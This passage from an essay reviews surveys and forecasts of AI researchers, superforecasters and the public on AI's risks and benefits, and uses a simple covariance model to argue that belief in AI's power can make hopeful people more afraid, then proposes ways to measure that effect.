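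When Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to respondents, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Yet respondents did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Some may have believed that useful work on it would have to wait for better systems, and some may have found it easier to want society to do more than to change their own research.

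Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so the results could overstate fear if worried researchers were more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the survey in connection with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey well by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This suggests that the 5% figure was not the result of committed worriers taking part, though it doesn't show that the figure is right.

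Self-selection can greatly affect the results of other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard University, and the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range. De Garis also polled self-selected audiences.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

AI has improved so much since 2023 that those answers are out of date. A larger survey of AI researchers, which O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's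 future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ too much to measure a trend, but opinion seems to have moved toward caution.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average was 21.5%. A financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. The experts rated only risks, so the study doesn't show how hopeful they were.

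The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more useful here because it asks the same people about both their hopes and their fears. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In spring 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported what share of each group expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A few weeks later, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave each group's estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

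| Group | Share expecting a positive effect | Estimated chance of a major harm event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| Public | 42.0% | 35% |

The more hopeful the group, the higher the chance of serious harm it gave. Three groups are far too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways. The harm in question, an event that kills 50 people, is also far smaller than extinction. Still, if hope were the main influence on how people judge AI's dangers, the more hopeful groups should have given lower estimates.

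The panel also made forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives their forecasts of the benefits. They expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. For 2050, they forecast 1.65 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if progress was slow, and 500,000 if it was rapid.

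When experts imagined more powerful AI, they expected both more good and more harm, but their forecasts of how satisfied people would be with their lives hardly changed.

Experts' estimates of catastrophe are much lower than those of many people at the AI companies. The experts' unconditional forecast was a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, though for a narrower event than Amodei's 25%. Many experts may be less worried because they expect less from the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

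Events have tended to support the laboratories on this point. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. People who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its dangers for that reason, rather than out of hope.

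*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with those ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, but they may also have seen no reason to study a problem that didn't worry them.

### Ratings of AI's risks and benefits

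In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate the risks and benefits of 71 possible AI developments, in areas from health care to warfare. The experts saw more benefit and less risk than the public did. When judging a development's overall value, the experts gave its risks a third as much weight as its benefits, while the public gave them half as much.

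That is what the affect heuristic would predict if experts like AI more. But in LEAP, experts were also more hopeful than the public, yet they gave a much higher chance of a major harm event. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. As in the older experiments, people asked how "risky" something is may report an overall feeling, whereas people asked about a specific event by a specific year have to give a probability. The two studies also surveyed different experts about different harms.

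Averages can obscure people who see both large risks and large benefits in AI. In *Whose AI?* (2022), Bao, Krause and colleagues grouped 2,700 American adults by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 33%, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The next largest, 28%, saw high risks and high benefits. Another 7% saw little of either.

Americans were also torn in more recent polls. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs, and they wanted to slow its development without stopping it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. Much of this ambivalence is easy to understand, because someone can look forward to new medicines and also dread losing a job. Hoping for superhuman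 machines while fearing extinction is harder to reconcile, because the machines people hope for are the same ones they fear could cause it.

### Why hopeful people can be more afraid

Belief in AI's power increases both hope and fear, because a machine that could cure every disease could probably also design a plague. People who expect AI to have little effect have no reason for either. The people most hopeful about AI are therefore not necessarily the least afraid of it.

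A simple model shows how this can hide the effect of hope. Let C be how powerful a person believes AI will be. Let H be the person's hope and F the person's fear, and suppose that

H = C + u

F = C − 0.3H + v

u stands for everything else that makes someone hopeful, such as a cheerful temperament or a sick relative who needs a cure, and v stands for everything else that makes someone afraid. All quantities are measured from the average, so 0 is an average person. C and u each have a variance of 1, and C, u and v are independent. The −0.3 is the complacency effect, which means that among people with the same belief in AI's power, each extra point of hope lowers fear by 0.3 points.

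Three imaginary people, all with v = 0, show what happens:

- Ann has average beliefs about AI's power and an average temperament, so C and u are 0. Her hope and fear are both 0.
- Ben believes that AI will be very powerful, so C is 2, but his temperament is average. His hope is 2 and his fear is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.
- Carla agrees with Ben about AI's power but is more hopeful by temperament, so u is 1. Her hope is 3 and her fear is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

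Carla and Ben agree about AI's power, so comparing them shows that Carla's extra hope has made her less afraid. Someone who compared only Ben and Ann would wrongly conclude that hope makes people careful, because Ben is both more hopeful and more afraid than Ann.

The same thing happens in a whole population. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Since C and u are independent, the variance of H is 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of H and C is 1. The covariance of H and F is therefore 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, which is positive, so hopeful people are more afraid on average, even though each point of hope lowers a person's fear by 0.3 points. On a graph of fear against hope, the best-fitting line would rise by 0.2 points of fear for every point of hope (0.4 divided by 2).

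The result depends on how much people disagree about AI's power. If the variance of C were only 0.2, the variance of H would be 1.2 and the covariance would be 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.16, so hopeful people would tend to be less afraid. This may be why ratings of familiar hazards tend to show an inverse link between risk and benefit. People disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, but they roughly agree about what natural gas can do, so their feelings account for more of the variation in how they rate gas.

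The model doesn't show that hope reduces fear of AI, because the 0.3 is invented. If hope had no effect, the covariance would be 1, which is also positive. The complacency claim could therefore still be true even if hopeful people are more afraid, as the three LEAP groups suggest. Good, Vinge and Amodei may all have feared AI because they believed in its power, not because hope made them careful.

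### Measuring the effect of hope

A survey could separate the two effects by asking people how powerful they expect AI to become and when, how much they want what it might bring, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Researchers could then compare people who agree about AI's power but differ in how much they want what it might bring. In the model, this comparison would recover the −0.3.

The survey would have to measure beliefs about AI's power (C) very well, though. If the measurement error were as large as the real variation between people, a standard regression would estimate the effect of hope as about +0.03, and the complacency effect would seem to have disappeared. One vague question about when human-level AI will arrive would probably not be enough.

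LEAP offers a way around this problem because it asked everyone to suppose the same rapid progress, which largely holds C constant. The institute could use the individual forecasts, though not the medians, to check whether the experts who expected the greatest benefits in that world also gave a lower chance of catastrophe. The panel would also need to ask its members how much they wanted such a world, since people can expect a benefit without wanting it.

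Temperament is another difficulty. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which describes an earlier forecasting tournament, reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some people may be gloomy about everything, and so have little hope for AI and a lot of fear of it, even if neither feeling affects the other. Asking about asteroids or nuclear war in the same survey would help researchers allow for this.

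An experiment would be better. Researchers could give randomly chosen people a reason to want advanced AI without making it seem more powerful. For example, they could tell these people that any new treatments would be free for everyone, and tell the others that only the rich could afford them. If hope makes people complacent in their beliefs about risk, the first group should give a lower probability of extinction. An article about AI curing cancer would be a poor choice, because it would also make AI seem more powerful. In the model, raising C by one point raises hope by 1 and fear by 0.7, while raising u by one point raises hope by 1 and lowers fear by 0.3.

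But reading a paragraph about free medicine is a weak substitute for spending years building AI. To learn about developers, researchers would need to survey people repeatedly, starting before they joined a laboratory, about AI's power, benefits and dangers. If their fear fell after they joined, compared with that of similar people who turned down the same job, something about the work would probably be making them complacent. It might be hope, but it might also be their salary, their colleagues or what they had learned about the systems. The survey should also ask how likely a catastrophe would be if their own company built superhuman AI first, and if a rival did. If employees at every company thought a catastrophe much less likely with their own company first, most of them would be overrating it.
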